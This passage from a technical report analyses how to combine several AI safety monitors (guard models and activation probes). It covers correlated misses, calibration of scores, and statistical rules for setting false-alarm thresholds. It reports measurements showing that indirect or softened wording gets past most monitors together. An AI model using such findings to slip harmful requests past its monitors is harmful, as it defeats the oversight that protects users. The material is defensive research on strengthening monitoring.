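where Fᵢ is the distribution of monitor i's score and C is the copula. The operator can therefore model each monitor separately and then choose C to fit the way they move together. Zhang, Theagarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas*, point out that earlier fusion rules for dependent sensors assumed known joint statistics, which are generally unavailable in advance. They build C from copulas for pairs of sensors, some of which describe a pair's dependence given the values of other sensors. Five monitors need ten such pair copulas, and fitting them takes a sufficient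 amount of joint data, so the method replaces an unrealistic assumption with a demand for data.

The choice of copula matters because alarms come from extreme scores. If two monitors have bell-curve scores with a correlation of 0.5 and each flags 100 of 10,000 harmless cases, the standard Gaussian copula implies that they share about 13 false alarms, a correlation of only 0.12 between their false alarms. Another copula could give the same correlation between scores but make extreme scores coincide more often, producing more shared false alarms. An operator therefore can't calculate how the stack will behave at a strict threshold from the score correlation alone.

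Choosing the monitors' own decision rules is even harder. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, studied two sensors that each send one yes or no. If the sensors are conditionally independent, likelihood ratio thresholds are optimal, so a sensor with 20 possible observations has only 21 rules worth considering, and a pair has 441 combinations. Without independence, the best rules may not be thresholds, which leaves 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion.

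Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large instance efficiently. The problem is NP-complete even when someone who saw both observations could always decide correctly. But the result describes the worst case, and it applies to designing each sensor's rule. If the rules are already fixed, combining the monitors' verdicts only requires the probability of each pattern of verdicts. An operator who keeps ordinary thresholds can also search for a good pair directly, since even 1,000 candidate thresholds per monitor give only a million pairs to test.

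### How many independent opinions a panel provides

Statisticians often summarize dependence as an effective number of independent observations. Suppose that n judges have the same error variance σ² and that every pair of them has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For m independent judges it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

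Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The models were evaluation judges, which researchers use to grade other models' outputs, not safety monitors. Each judge decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. Over 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of judges was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18.

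All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%, while a simulation of independent judges with similar error rates reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Across the datasets, established weighting methods recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers.

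As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.6 here. Kohli concludes that no panel of current models can exceed that limit, but this holds only if new judges are as correlated with the panel as its present members are with each other.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found judges for which this isn't so. Their main panel used five open-weight models (models that anyone can download), each with two styles of prompt, to pick the better of two responses. The average correlation was 0.206, which gives an effective number of 3.51 for ten judges. They also tested frontier models, the most capable ones available, on 400 of the same comparisons:

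| Panel | Average correlation | Effective number | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok models | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The frontier models rarely erred, but when they did, they tended to err together. Mixing providers made little difference. Frontier models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among those from Google. The correlation between frontier and open-weight models was only 0.07. Adding the weaker models to the six frontier ones doubled the effective number.

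It barely improved accuracy, though, and the panel with the lowest effective number was the most accurate. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict how well a majority vote will do. It describes the variance of an average and doesn't account for how good the judges are. It is also less useful for safety monitors because it uses one correlation over all errors, even though shared misses and shared false alarms have opposite effects on the any-trip rule.

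### Shared difficulty and shared mechanism

Two monitors may miss the same request because it is hard for almost any monitor to recognize, or because they work in similar ways and have the same flaw. Tsitsiklis observes that assuming conditional independence is reasonable for detecting a known signal in independent noise, but that the assumption fails when the signal is unknown. Harmful requests resemble an unknown signal because they vary in subject and wording.

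Two monitors' misses can be strongly correlated just because some harmful requests are harder to detect than others. Suppose three quarters of harmful requests are plain and one quarter are veiled, and each monitor misses 5% of the plain ones and 65% of the veiled ones. Each then misses 20% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each type, both monitors miss about 11% of all harmful requests, instead of the 4% expected if their misses were independent overall. The correlation between their misses is 0.42.

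A common-cause failure is an engineering term for a single event, such as a power cut, that disables several redundant components. Such failures limit what redundancy can achieve. Suppose a common cause makes every monitor miss the same 5% of harmful cases, and all other misses are independent. Two monitors that each miss 20% of harmful cases overall will then both miss 7.4% of them. Five such monitors will all miss just over 5%, and adding more cannot lower the rate below 5%.

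Karne measured how often safety monitors fail together on the 344 harmful requests that the protected model answered only when they were softened. With each pair's thresholds set so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts in total, 15 of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than independence predicts. The next table instead uses each monitor's own 1% threshold, because Karne's counts at that setting allow a calculation of both correlations. (WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 are guard classifiers. Latent Guard compares the protected model's activations with those for known harmful and harmless prompts.)

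| Pair | Misses of each | Both miss if independent | Both miss, measured | Correlation of misses | Correlation of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard and Qwen3Guard | 177, 245 | 126 | 166 | 0.51 | about 0.5 |
| Two probes | 270, 259 | 203 | 231 | 0.45 | about 0.4 |
| WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard | 177, 153 | 79 | 108 | 0.34 | about 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard and Latent Guard | 153, 261 | 116 | 118 | 0.03 | about 0.2 |
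| Llama Guard 3 and Latent Guard | 321, 261 | 244 | 245 | 0.04 | about 0.1 |

Qwen3Guard caught 29% of the 344 requests but only 6% (11) of the 177 that WildGuard missed. Shared training data may explain some of the overlap in the table. Karne trained the probes on WildGuardMix, and WildGuard's developers also used that collection's training portion. WildGuard's misses have correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 with the probes' misses, compared with 0.01 and 0.13 for gpt-oss-safeguard's. This comparison is only suggestive, because gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts also vary randomly from run to run, which lowers any correlation.

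Karne did find one common cause: all seven monitors flagged fewer requests when the wording was less explicit, even though the intent was the same. To test whether wording drove the verdict, Karne calculated the average difference in Qwen3Guard's activations from indirect to blunt versions of the same request. Adding that difference to the activations for indirect requests, without changing their text, raised the share flagged from 26% to 100%. A difference calculated only from harmless requests still raised it to 96%. Qwen3Guard therefore seems to treat bluntness itself as a sign of harm, and a second monitor that does the same would fail on the same requests.

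Training can reduce such a flaw. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests, each worded at three levels of explicitness. The fine-tuned monitor detected 89% of new indirect requests that the protected model answered, up from 24% at the same false positive rate. But it also flagged 9% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, up from 0.4%.

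Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to directly separate the effects of task difficulty and safeguard mechanism. They tested each of their seven safeguards on the same 100 harmful tasks, with prompts tailored to that safeguard, and recorded which tasks got through. The average correlation between two safeguards was 0.585, excluding the guard classifier, which stopped nearly everything. By the formula for judges, six safeguards with this correlation would be equivalent to only 1.5 independent ones.

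Yet two runs with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, because the same tasks tended to succeed each time. None of the 21 pairs exceeded 0.62 by more than 0.026, well within the measurement's uncertainty. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each task succeeded without safeguards, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so task difficulty accounted for 71% of it. On a second model that refuses more readily, the same adjustment removed only 34% of the correlation.

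These results suggest that much of the apparent overlap comes from the tasks and the protected model, and would remain if the operator swapped one safeguard for another. They don't rule out shared mechanisms, since the two probes, which use the same model's activations and the same training data, had the highest correlation of any pair both before and after the adjustment. Because the prompts differed between safeguards, the experiment shows which tasks got past both but not whether any single prompt would have.

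### Choosing monitors that complement each other

Two monitors can make a poor pair even if their misses have a low correlation. The misses of Llama Guard 3 and Latent Guard are almost uncorrelated, but 245 of the 344 requests get past both because each monitor alone misses most of them. The misses of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard are much more correlated, yet only 108 requests get past both. When each pair has a total false positive rate of 1%, the first pair misses 263 requests and the second misses 163.

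The correlation can also be low when one monitor is entirely redundant. Suppose one monitor misses 20% of harmful cases and a better one misses 5%, and the weaker monitor misses every case that the better one misses. Adding the weaker monitor then catches no more harmful cases, but the correlation between their misses is only 0.46, because it can't reach 1 unless both monitors have the same miss rate.

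The opposite error is also possible. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all their safeguards on the same 800 prompts, two had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on the unprotected model's answers. The blocking thresholds were too strict for those prompts, so the correlation doesn't show whether the safeguards would complement each other at looser ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison.

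The average correlation is even less informative for a larger set of monitors. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in one group of judges, the average correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable, because that group can still be large enough to decide the vote.

A more direct method is to start with the best single monitor, collect the harmful cases it misses and test each candidate on those. Any candidate that catches many of them is worth trying in the stack, with both thresholds tightened to keep the total false positive rate fixed. Overlapping false alarms help here because they let both monitors keep looser thresholds. The pair should then detect more harmful cases than the best monitor alone at the same total false positive rate. Karne's best any-trip pair fails this test, missing 163 requests at a false positive rate of 1%, while gpt-oss-safeguard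 alone misses 153.

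## What calibration and data does score fusion need?

The ideal form of score fusion adds log-likelihood ratios, but monitors output scores, so an operator has to convert each score into a log-likelihood ratio, allow for overlap between monitors and set a threshold on the total. Setting the threshold requires only harmless traffic, which is plentiful, but the other two steps also require harmful cases, which are scarce.

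### Why raw scores can't simply be added

Monitors score on different scales. A guard's score may be a probability between 0 and 1, while Latent Guard's is the difference between two similarities and can be negative. If one monitor's scores run from 0 to 1 and another's from −10 to 10, the first monitor has little effect on a plain sum.

Even probabilities of harm don't add up correctly, because each one includes a base rate. If a share π of the monitor's training data was harmful and its probability p is accurate for data of that kind, Bayes' rule gives a likelihood ratio of

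L = p / (1 − p) × (1 − π) / π

The guard in the first example gave a request 0.70, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2.3 if half its training data was harmful, but 21 if only a tenth was. Averaging probabilities also understates the evidence when monitors agree. If 1% of cases are harmful and two independent monitors each correctly put the probability of harm at 50%, each has found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99. Multiplying the two ratios gives 9,801, which makes the probability of harm 99%, but the average is still 50%.

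Some scores also saturate, bunching up at one end of the scale, as gpt-oss-safeguard's did near 1 in Karne's tests. Thresholds meant to give that monitor false positive rates of 5% and 10% gave 4.0% and 7.2%, probably because many scores were tied. Storing scores as log-odds reduces rounding errors (a probability of 0.99999999, for example, becomes 18.4), but it can't remove variation between runs. Fine-tuning can also cause saturation. One guard that Karne fine-tuned without ordinary harmless prompts gave 7 to 11% of such prompts a score near 1, which raised its threshold for a 1% false positive rate to 0.9995.

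### How well calibrated are guard models?

A monitor's probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the cases it rates at 80% are harmful. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group predictions by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured calibration error for nine guard models on public benchmarks. The lowest average error was 14.4 percentage points for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4 for responses (MD-Judge). Several guards were more than 90% confident in most of their predictions. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had a high F1 score of 92.8 but a calibration error of 34.9 points. The error also depended on which model had written the text. Llama Guard's error was 10.5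 points on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4 on responses from Solar.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guards with six general-purpose language models on the same items. On benchmarks that didn't overlap with the guards' known training data, the guards averaged 13 points of error, against 20.5 for the general-purpose models. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a constant T chosen on labelled cases. The best T ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, and scaling cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

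Temperature scaling doesn't change how a monitor ranks cases, so it makes no difference to a monitor with its own threshold. It matters when an operator adds log-odds, because a monitor's overconfidence then acts as extra weight. Adding the raw log-odds of these two models would overweight Llama, which flagged 85% of harmless items, by a factor of 3.3 relative to OLMo.

The three bell-curve monitors from earlier show how much such an error reduces detection. With equal weights, which are correct for these monitors, score fusion detects 87% of harmful cases at a false positive rate of 1%. If one monitor gets twice the weight of each of the others, detection falls to 83%. It falls to 73% at 3.3 times the weight, 64% at five times and 52% at ten times. The any-trip rule detects 56%. Score fusion therefore still works well with roughly correct weights, but an operator who adds uncalibrated scores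 could lose all of its advantage over the any-trip rule.

Liu and colleagues also tested two corrections that need no labels. Contextual calibration divides a guard's probabilities by those it gives to an input with no content, such as a single space. This slightly lowered Llama Guard's average error on prompts, from 28.5 to 25.8 points, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4 to 24.1. Batch calibration divides by the guard's average probabilities over a batch of unlabelled cases, which works badly when nearly all the cases are of one kind. On a benchmark of only harmful prompts, it raised Llama Guard's error from 32.6 to 43.2 points. Live traffic has the opposite imbalance, since almost all of it is harmless.

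### From scores to likelihood ratios

Logistic scaling, also known as Platt scaling, assumes that the log-odds of harm rise in a straight line with the score s:

ln [ p / (1 − p) ] = a·s + b

The operator collects labelled harmful and harmless cases and chooses the a and b that make the labels most probable. Subtracting ln [ π / (1 − π) ], where π is now the harmful share of those cases, gives the log-likelihood ratio. The slope a becomes the monitor's weight in the fused sum. Unlike temperature scaling, this method can also correct a monitor that favours one answer, because b shifts every score.

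The straight line has only two numbers to fit, so a few hundred labelled cases may be enough. It is exactly right for the bell-curve monitors, whose log-likelihood ratio at score s is 2s − 2. It is wrong if harmful scores are more spread out than harmless ones, because the true log-likelihood ratio then curves upwards at high scores.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of harm, so it doesn't fit a straight line. Suppose an operator sorts 40 labelled cases from lowest to highest score and divides them into four groups of ten, with 2, 5, 3 and 9 harmful cases. The third group breaks the assumption because it has fewer harmful cases than the second. The method merges these two groups, giving probabilities of 20%, 40%, 40% and 90%.

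This flexibility requires more data, often a thousand labelled cases or more, and the method is weakest at the highest scores. If the 20 highest-scoring cases are all harmful, it assigns that range a probability of 100% and therefore an infinite likelihood ratio. That monitor could then determine the outcome regardless of the others' scores. Operators can prevent this by capping the ratio.

Density-ratio estimation estimates the likelihood ratio directly by comparing how often each score occurs among harmful and harmless cases. Suppose a narrow range of scores contains 5 of 100 harmful cases and 10 of 10,000 harmless ones. The estimated ratio is 5% over 0.1%, or 50. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 17 to 146. Smoothing across neighboring ranges reduces the random error but may hide real differences between them.

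The extra modelling doesn't always help. Schirmer and colleagues compared a single threshold on one monitor's raw score with a method that learns a separate density estimator for each step of an output. The simple threshold detected wrong mathematical answers about as well, and detected them earlier.

All three conversions treat each monitor separately, so adding their results still assumes conditional independence. A learned logistic combiner fits all the monitors together:

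ln [ p / (1 − p) ] = b + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ

Score fusion with learned weights can reduce the weight of two monitors that repeat each other or, as in the earlier example of correlated scores, give a weak monitor a negative weight. But it needs every monitor's score on the same labelled cases. None of the monitors can have trained on those cases, because a monitor that had would look better than it is and get too much weight.

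The training sample doesn't have to match the base rate of live traffic. Including more harmful cases adds the same amount to every case's log-odds, which changes the intercept b but leaves the weights the same if the model is right. An operator can therefore train on 500 harmful and 10,000 harmless cases, ignore b, and set the threshold using harmless traffic.

A useful check on any fused likelihood ratio needs no harmful cases at all. Averaged over harmless cases, a correct likelihood ratio equals 1, because

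Σ P(y | harmless) × P(y | harmful) / P(y | harmless) = Σ P(y | harmful) = 1

In the earlier example where monitor C was counted three times, the average would be about 50, and 10,000 harmless cases would easily reveal the error. An average below 1 is a less reliable sign of an error. Rare reports with very high ratios contribute much of the average, so a small sample can give an average below 1 even when the ratio is correct.

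### How many cases are enough?

Suppose an operator sets a threshold so that a share α of m harmless cases raises an alarm. The precision of the estimated false positive rate depends on the number of alarms, mα. The standard error of a count of rare events is about the square root of the count, so the relative standard error of the false positive rate is about 1/√(mα).

| Harmless cases | Target 1% | Target 0.1% | Target 0.01% |
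|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 alarms, 32% error | 1 alarm, 100% error | too few |
| 10,000 | 100 alarms, 10% error | 10 alarms, 32% error | 1 alarm, 100% error |
| 100,000 | 1,000 alarms, 3% error | 100 alarms, 10% error | 10 alarms, 32% error |

A threshold set on 100,000 harmless cases to flag 0.1% of them will usually flag between 0.08% and 0.12% of similar traffic. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their 1% thresholds on 805 instructions, so each threshold depended on about eight prompts, and the share it flags has a relative error of about 35%.

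Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a formula for operators who want to be confident of staying within a limit. Even the strictest usable threshold, set at the highest harmless score, requires

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

cases, where δ is the accepted chance of exceeding the limit. At 95% confidence, this is 59 cases for a limit of 5%, the 299 mentioned earlier for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. With more cases, the operator can lower the threshold. By the same method, an operator with 100,000 cases and a limit of 0.1% could let about 83 of them raise an alarm, instead of 100.

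*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a simpler bound that is much looser at low rates. For the same 100,000 cases, it guarantees only that a threshold flagging 0.1% of them will flag at most 0.53% of new cases. The bound is loose because it covers every possible threshold at once.

These figures are for independent cases. Ten attempts at one task are closer to one case than to ten, and prompts from one user may resemble each other. One of Gao's tests of agent monitors had only 23 independent harmless cases. A limit of 10% requires 29, so Gao's procedure did not set a threshold.

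The number of harmful cases limits precision in the same way. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (Hajek and Kang, 2022) gives an error bound for a measured ROC curve. At 95% confidence, with many harmless cases, the curve may be off by up to 14 percentage points with 100 harmful cases and about 5 points with Karne's 647 harmful requests.

Estimating how monitors behave jointly is even harder. Ten monitors can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of alarms, each with its own probability for harmful cases and for harmless ones. A sample of 647 harmful cases would leave at least 377 patterns with no examples, and in practice far more, because most cases would fall into a few patterns. A logistic combiner for the same ten verdicts has only 11 numbers to fit. Adding a term for every pair of monitors raises this to 56, which may be a reasonable compromise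 when there are several hundred harmful cases.

### When traffic differs from the calibration data

More data reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help if the data come from the wrong source. As noted earlier, Karne's 1% thresholds for WildChat flagged 2.0 to 3.6% of prompts from another collection of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M. With 10,000 prompts, sampling error would rarely move the rate outside 0.8 to 1.2%, so the collections themselves must differ. For example, 79% of the LMSYS prompts are in English, compared with 46% of those from WildChat. Karne then reset the thresholds to flag 1% of LMSYS and counted the misses among the 344 requests that the protected model answered only when they were softened:

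| Monitor | Missed with WildChat thresholds | Missed with LMSYS thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 177 | 258 |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 330 |
| Latent Guard | 261 | 283 |
| Linear probe | 270 | 326 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 330 |

With the change in traffic, Qwen3Guard goes from slightly better than Latent Guard to much worse, so the change affects the best weights as well as the threshold.

Curated prompts are an especially poor substitute for real traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that use a protected model's internal signals, and a simple text filter, with thresholds set to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6 to 27.2% of the harmless user prompts in ToxicChat, depending on the protected model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target.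 Thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat did better, so the small size of the calibration set (200 prompts) wasn't the main cause.

Resetting the thresholds on ToxicChat brought MTK's false positive rate close to 5%, but it also showed that the earlier detection rates had been too high. A linear probe on Llama 2 had seemed to catch 95% of attacks, but it caught 71% with the new threshold and 36% at a 1% false positive rate. Small errors in the threshold can also change the detection rate substantially. Against one family of attacks on Llama 2, MTK's detection rate rose from 11% to 100% as its false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

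Other tests found even larger errors. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a text-similarity guardrail for agents raised no alarms on 192 calibration replies for either of two models. On new legitimate replies with different request templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for the other. If the new replies had resembled the old ones, the true rate would almost certainly have been below 1.6%. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate were moved between two datasets. The rate was too high in 20 of 32 configurations and reached 79% in the worst. Resetting the threshold on harmless cases from the new dataset solved the problem every time.

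Alotaibi and Ahmed's results suggest why thresholds transfer badly. One of their probes separated two harmless collections from each other better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. A monitor that responds so strongly to the source of a text will need a new threshold whenever the source changes.

The obvious remedy is to recalibrate on recent live traffic. Operators may not need to label it if harmful requests are much rarer than the permitted false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the operator sets a threshold that flags 100 of 100,000 recent requests. At worst, ten of those 100 are harmful, so the false positive rate is 0.09% instead of the intended 0.1%. But if the target were 0.01%, the threshold would flag only ten requests, and it would be far too strict if all ten were harmful.

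Operators have no equivalent remedy for harmful cases, because they can't collect a representative sample of attacks that nobody has noticed. They rely instead on benchmarks and known jailbreaks, and detection can depend heavily on which ones they choose. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts modelled on one family of attacks. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered average detection of the other families from 47% to 10% and did not improve detection of the targeted one.

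### Fusing scores with only harmless data

An operator without harmful examples can still put scores on a common scale by turning each into a p-value. If k of m harmless calibration cases score at least as high as the new case, its p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

A harmless case gets a p-value of α or less with probability at most α, so a p-value of 0.01 means the same thing for every monitor. Karne's averaged ranks are an example of this approach. The approach removes differences of scale, but it can't be used to tell which monitor detects harm better.

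The Bonferroni correction, which here means multiplying the smallest p-value by n, and Fisher's sum of logarithms are two ways to combine the p-values p₁, …, pₙ of n monitors. Two other rules are:

- The harmonic mean is n / Σ(1/pᵢ). The smallest p-values dominate it, but other small ones also count.
- The Cauchy rule averages tan[π(0.5 − pᵢ)] (here π is the usual 3.14) and converts the average T back into a p-value, 0.5 − arctan(T)/π.

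An e-value is an alternative to a p-value in which larger numbers are more suspicious. Any non-negative quantity whose average over harmless cases is at most 1 is an e-value, so a correct likelihood ratio qualifies. By Markov's inequality, a harmless case has an e-value of 1/α or more with probability at most α. An operator with only harmless data can convert each monitor's p-value, p, into the e-value 1/(2√p) and average the e-values across monitors.

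The table applies these rules to two cases. In the first, one of five monitors gives a p-value of 0.004 and the others give 0.5. In the second, the p-values are 0.004, 0.02, 0.02, 0.3 and 0.5. For e-values, the table shows the reciprocal of their average, which has the same guarantee as a p-value.

| Rule | One suspicious monitor | Three suspicious monitors | Is the false positive rate guaranteed if monitors are dependent? |
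|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.020 | 0.020 | Yes |
| Harmonic mean | 0.019 | 0.014 | Only approximately, at low rates |
| Harmonic mean × e ln n | 0.085 | 0.062 | Yes |
| Cauchy | 0.020 | 0.014 | Only approximately, at low rates |
| Fisher | 0.084 | 0.0007 | No |
| Averaged e-values | 0.47 | 0.30 | Yes |

Fisher's method gains by far the most from agreement between monitors, but its p-values are correct only if the monitors are independent on harmless cases. The harmonic mean and Cauchy rules gain a little from agreement and tolerate many kinds of dependence. To guarantee that the harmonic mean is valid under any dependence, it must be multiplied by a correction factor, and e ln n is large enough for n monitors. With five monitors this factor is 4.4, and the corrected p-value is larger than Bonferroni's in both cases.

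The Cauchy rule also has a flaw that matters for specialist monitors, because one monitor's unusually low suspicion score can hide another's alarm. A p-value of 0.9999 contributes a large negative number that exactly cancels the contribution of a p-value of 0.0001.

Averaged e-values keep their guarantee however the monitors depend on each other, because the expected value of a sum always equals the sum of the expected values. Multiplying e-values accumulates evidence much faster, but the product is guaranteed to be an e-value only if the monitors are independent on harmless cases. With 10,000 calibration cases, though, averaging could never raise an alarm at a guaranteed false positive rate of 1%. That rate requires an average e-value of 100, and the lowest possible p-value, about 0.0001, gives an e-value of only 50.

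Likelihood ratios make better e-values. They require a guess about what harmful cases look like, but a wrong guess only lowers the detection rate. The guarantee holds as long as their average over harmless cases is at most 1. For specialist monitors, averaging the ratios is also the best rule, as the earlier comparison of sums and maximums showed.

Markov's inequality also limits the false positive rate of a vote. If each of n monitors has a false positive rate of F, the average number of false alarms per harmless case is nF, so the probability that at least k monitors flag a harmless case is at most nF/k. For example, if five monitors each flag 0.4% of harmless cases, a 2-of-5 vote flags at most 1% of them, however much the monitors' mistakes overlap.

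These guarantees matter most when the operator has only separate calibration data for each monitor, for instance from different vendors. An operator who has run all the monitors on the same harmless traffic can combine the scores with any rule, including Fisher's, and choose the threshold that flags the permitted share of that traffic. That threshold accounts for any dependence between the monitors because the scores already reflect it.

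### Thresholds with a conformal guarantee

Conformal risk control is a general method for choosing a threshold that keeps an error rate within a limit. For false alarms, the method of Schirmer and colleagues amounts to choosing the loosest threshold for which

(false alarms in the calibration set + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ α

With 10,000 harmless cases and a limit of 1%, it allows 99 false alarms. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from any particular set may still produce a false alarm rate above the limit. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version that keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen probability. Because it is stricter, it detected less in their experiments on mathematical answers.

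*CARE* (2026), a paper on checking medical summaries, gives the conditions for the average guarantee. The calibration and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, and moving the threshold in one direction must never increase the error. The method chooses only one number, so it suits score fusion, which has a single threshold. It suits the any-trip rule only if the operator sets all the monitors' thresholds from one number, as Karne did by keeping their false positive rates equal. *CARE* uses a different procedure for an error that depends on two settings.

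An overall guarantee can hide a high error rate in one part of the traffic. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) therefore sets a separate threshold and error limit for each type of field in an agent's tool calls. Its formula requires at least 99 labelled examples of a type for a limit of 1%. The method pools types that it can't certify individually into one high-risk group. An error here means letting a violation through, so the calibration data must include labelled violations.

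### Estimating error rates without labels

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate the error rates of several observers from their patterns of agreement, without knowing the right answers. If three monitors usually agree and a fourth often disagrees with them, the fourth is probably the least accurate, provided the monitors are conditionally independent.

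Each monitor has an unknown detection rate and false positive rate, and the base rate is unknown too. Three monitors therefore have seven unknowns, and the frequencies of their eight alarm patterns provide exactly seven independent figures. Two monitors have five unknowns but only three figures, so the method needs at least three. It starts from a guess, such as the majority vote, and repeats two steps:

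1. Use the current error rates and base rate to calculate the probability that each case is harmful.
2. Use those probabilities to recalculate the error rates and the base rate.

The procedure stops when the estimates settle. An operator could then use them as Chair–Varshney weights.

The assumption of independence is the weak point for AI monitors. Karne's pairs of monitors shared roughly 10 to 50 false alarms per 10,000 harmless prompts, or 1,000 to 5,000 per million. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a million requests would include only 100 harmful ones, so most cases that two monitors both flag would be harmless. The procedure could then mistake whatever causes the shared false alarms for harm. A few hundred labelled cases, or false positive rates measured separately on harmless traffic, would make this mistake less likely.

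Hajek and Kang also describe a way to estimate the whole ROC curve without labels. It needs only harmless cases if the operator already knows each case's exact likelihood ratio, because weighting harmless cases by their ratios reproduces the distribution of harmful ones. The method can't supply those ratios, which operators of AI monitors lack.

### What the any-trip rule needs

The any-trip rule also needs calibration, but only on harmless cases. The next table compares the rule with the other methods. Every method that ends in a threshold also needs enough harmless cases to set that threshold.

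| Method | Harmful cases needed | Must all monitors score the same cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Any-trip, budget divided in advance | None | No |
| Any-trip, thresholds tightened together | None | Harmless cases only |
| Combined p-values or ranks, one threshold | None | Harmless cases only |
| Logistic scaling of each monitor, then a sum | Perhaps a hundred or more | Harmless cases only |
| Isotonic or density-ratio estimates, then a sum | Many hundreds | Harmless cases only |
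| Learned logistic combiner | Several hundred | Yes |
| Full table of patterns for ten monitors | Many thousands | Yes |
| Dawid–Skene | None labelled, but some in the traffic | Yes |

The numbers of harmful cases are rough. They depend on how well the monitors separate harmful cases from harmless ones and on how much precision the operator wants.

Dividing the false-alarm limit among monitors moves each threshold further into the tail of the harmless scores. If five monitors share a limit of 0.1% equally, each may flag only 0.02%, or 20 of 100,000 harmless cases. Each monitor's rate then has a relative error of 22%. These errors partly cancel in the total rate, which has a relative error of about 10% if the monitors are independent, the same as a single threshold on a fused score.

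If a change in traffic triples every monitor's false positive rate, the any-trip rule's total false positive rate can triple too, and a fused score's can rise just as much. Resetting thresholds on fresh harmless traffic restores the intended rate in both cases. Score fusion's weights may still reflect old attacks, though. After the reset, outdated weights can't raise the false positive rate, but they can lower the detection rate, and the operator can't measure that drop using harmless traffic alone.

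## Does score fusion beat the any-trip rule in tests?

Score fusion needs more data than the any-trip rule, so it is worth using only if it detects noticeably more. Few researchers have compared the two rules on AI monitors at the same overall false positive rate. Karne compared them this way for every pair of seven monitors. Most other tests compare fused scores with a single monitor, a vote or a maximum. The largest comparison comes from biometrics, where researchers tested eight rules on the faces and fingerprints of about 187,000 people.

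### Seven monitors in 21 pairs

Karne held each pair of monitors to a total false positive rate of 1% under both rules. Karne tightened the two thresholds together for the any-trip rule and averaged the two monitors' ranks for score fusion. The protected model answered 344 requests only when they were softened, and the table shows how many of these some of the pairs missed.

| Pair | Better monitor alone | Any-trip | Averaged ranks |
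|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 | 163 | 133 |
| Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 | 208 | 172 |
| Qwen3Guard and linear probe | 245 | 274 | 225 |
| Two probes | 259 | 276 | 232 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard and Latent Guard | 153 | 190 | 211 |
| WildGuard and Latent Guard | 177 | 194 | 228 |
| WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 | 177 | 219 | 296 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard and Llama Guard 3 | 153 | 216 | 305 |

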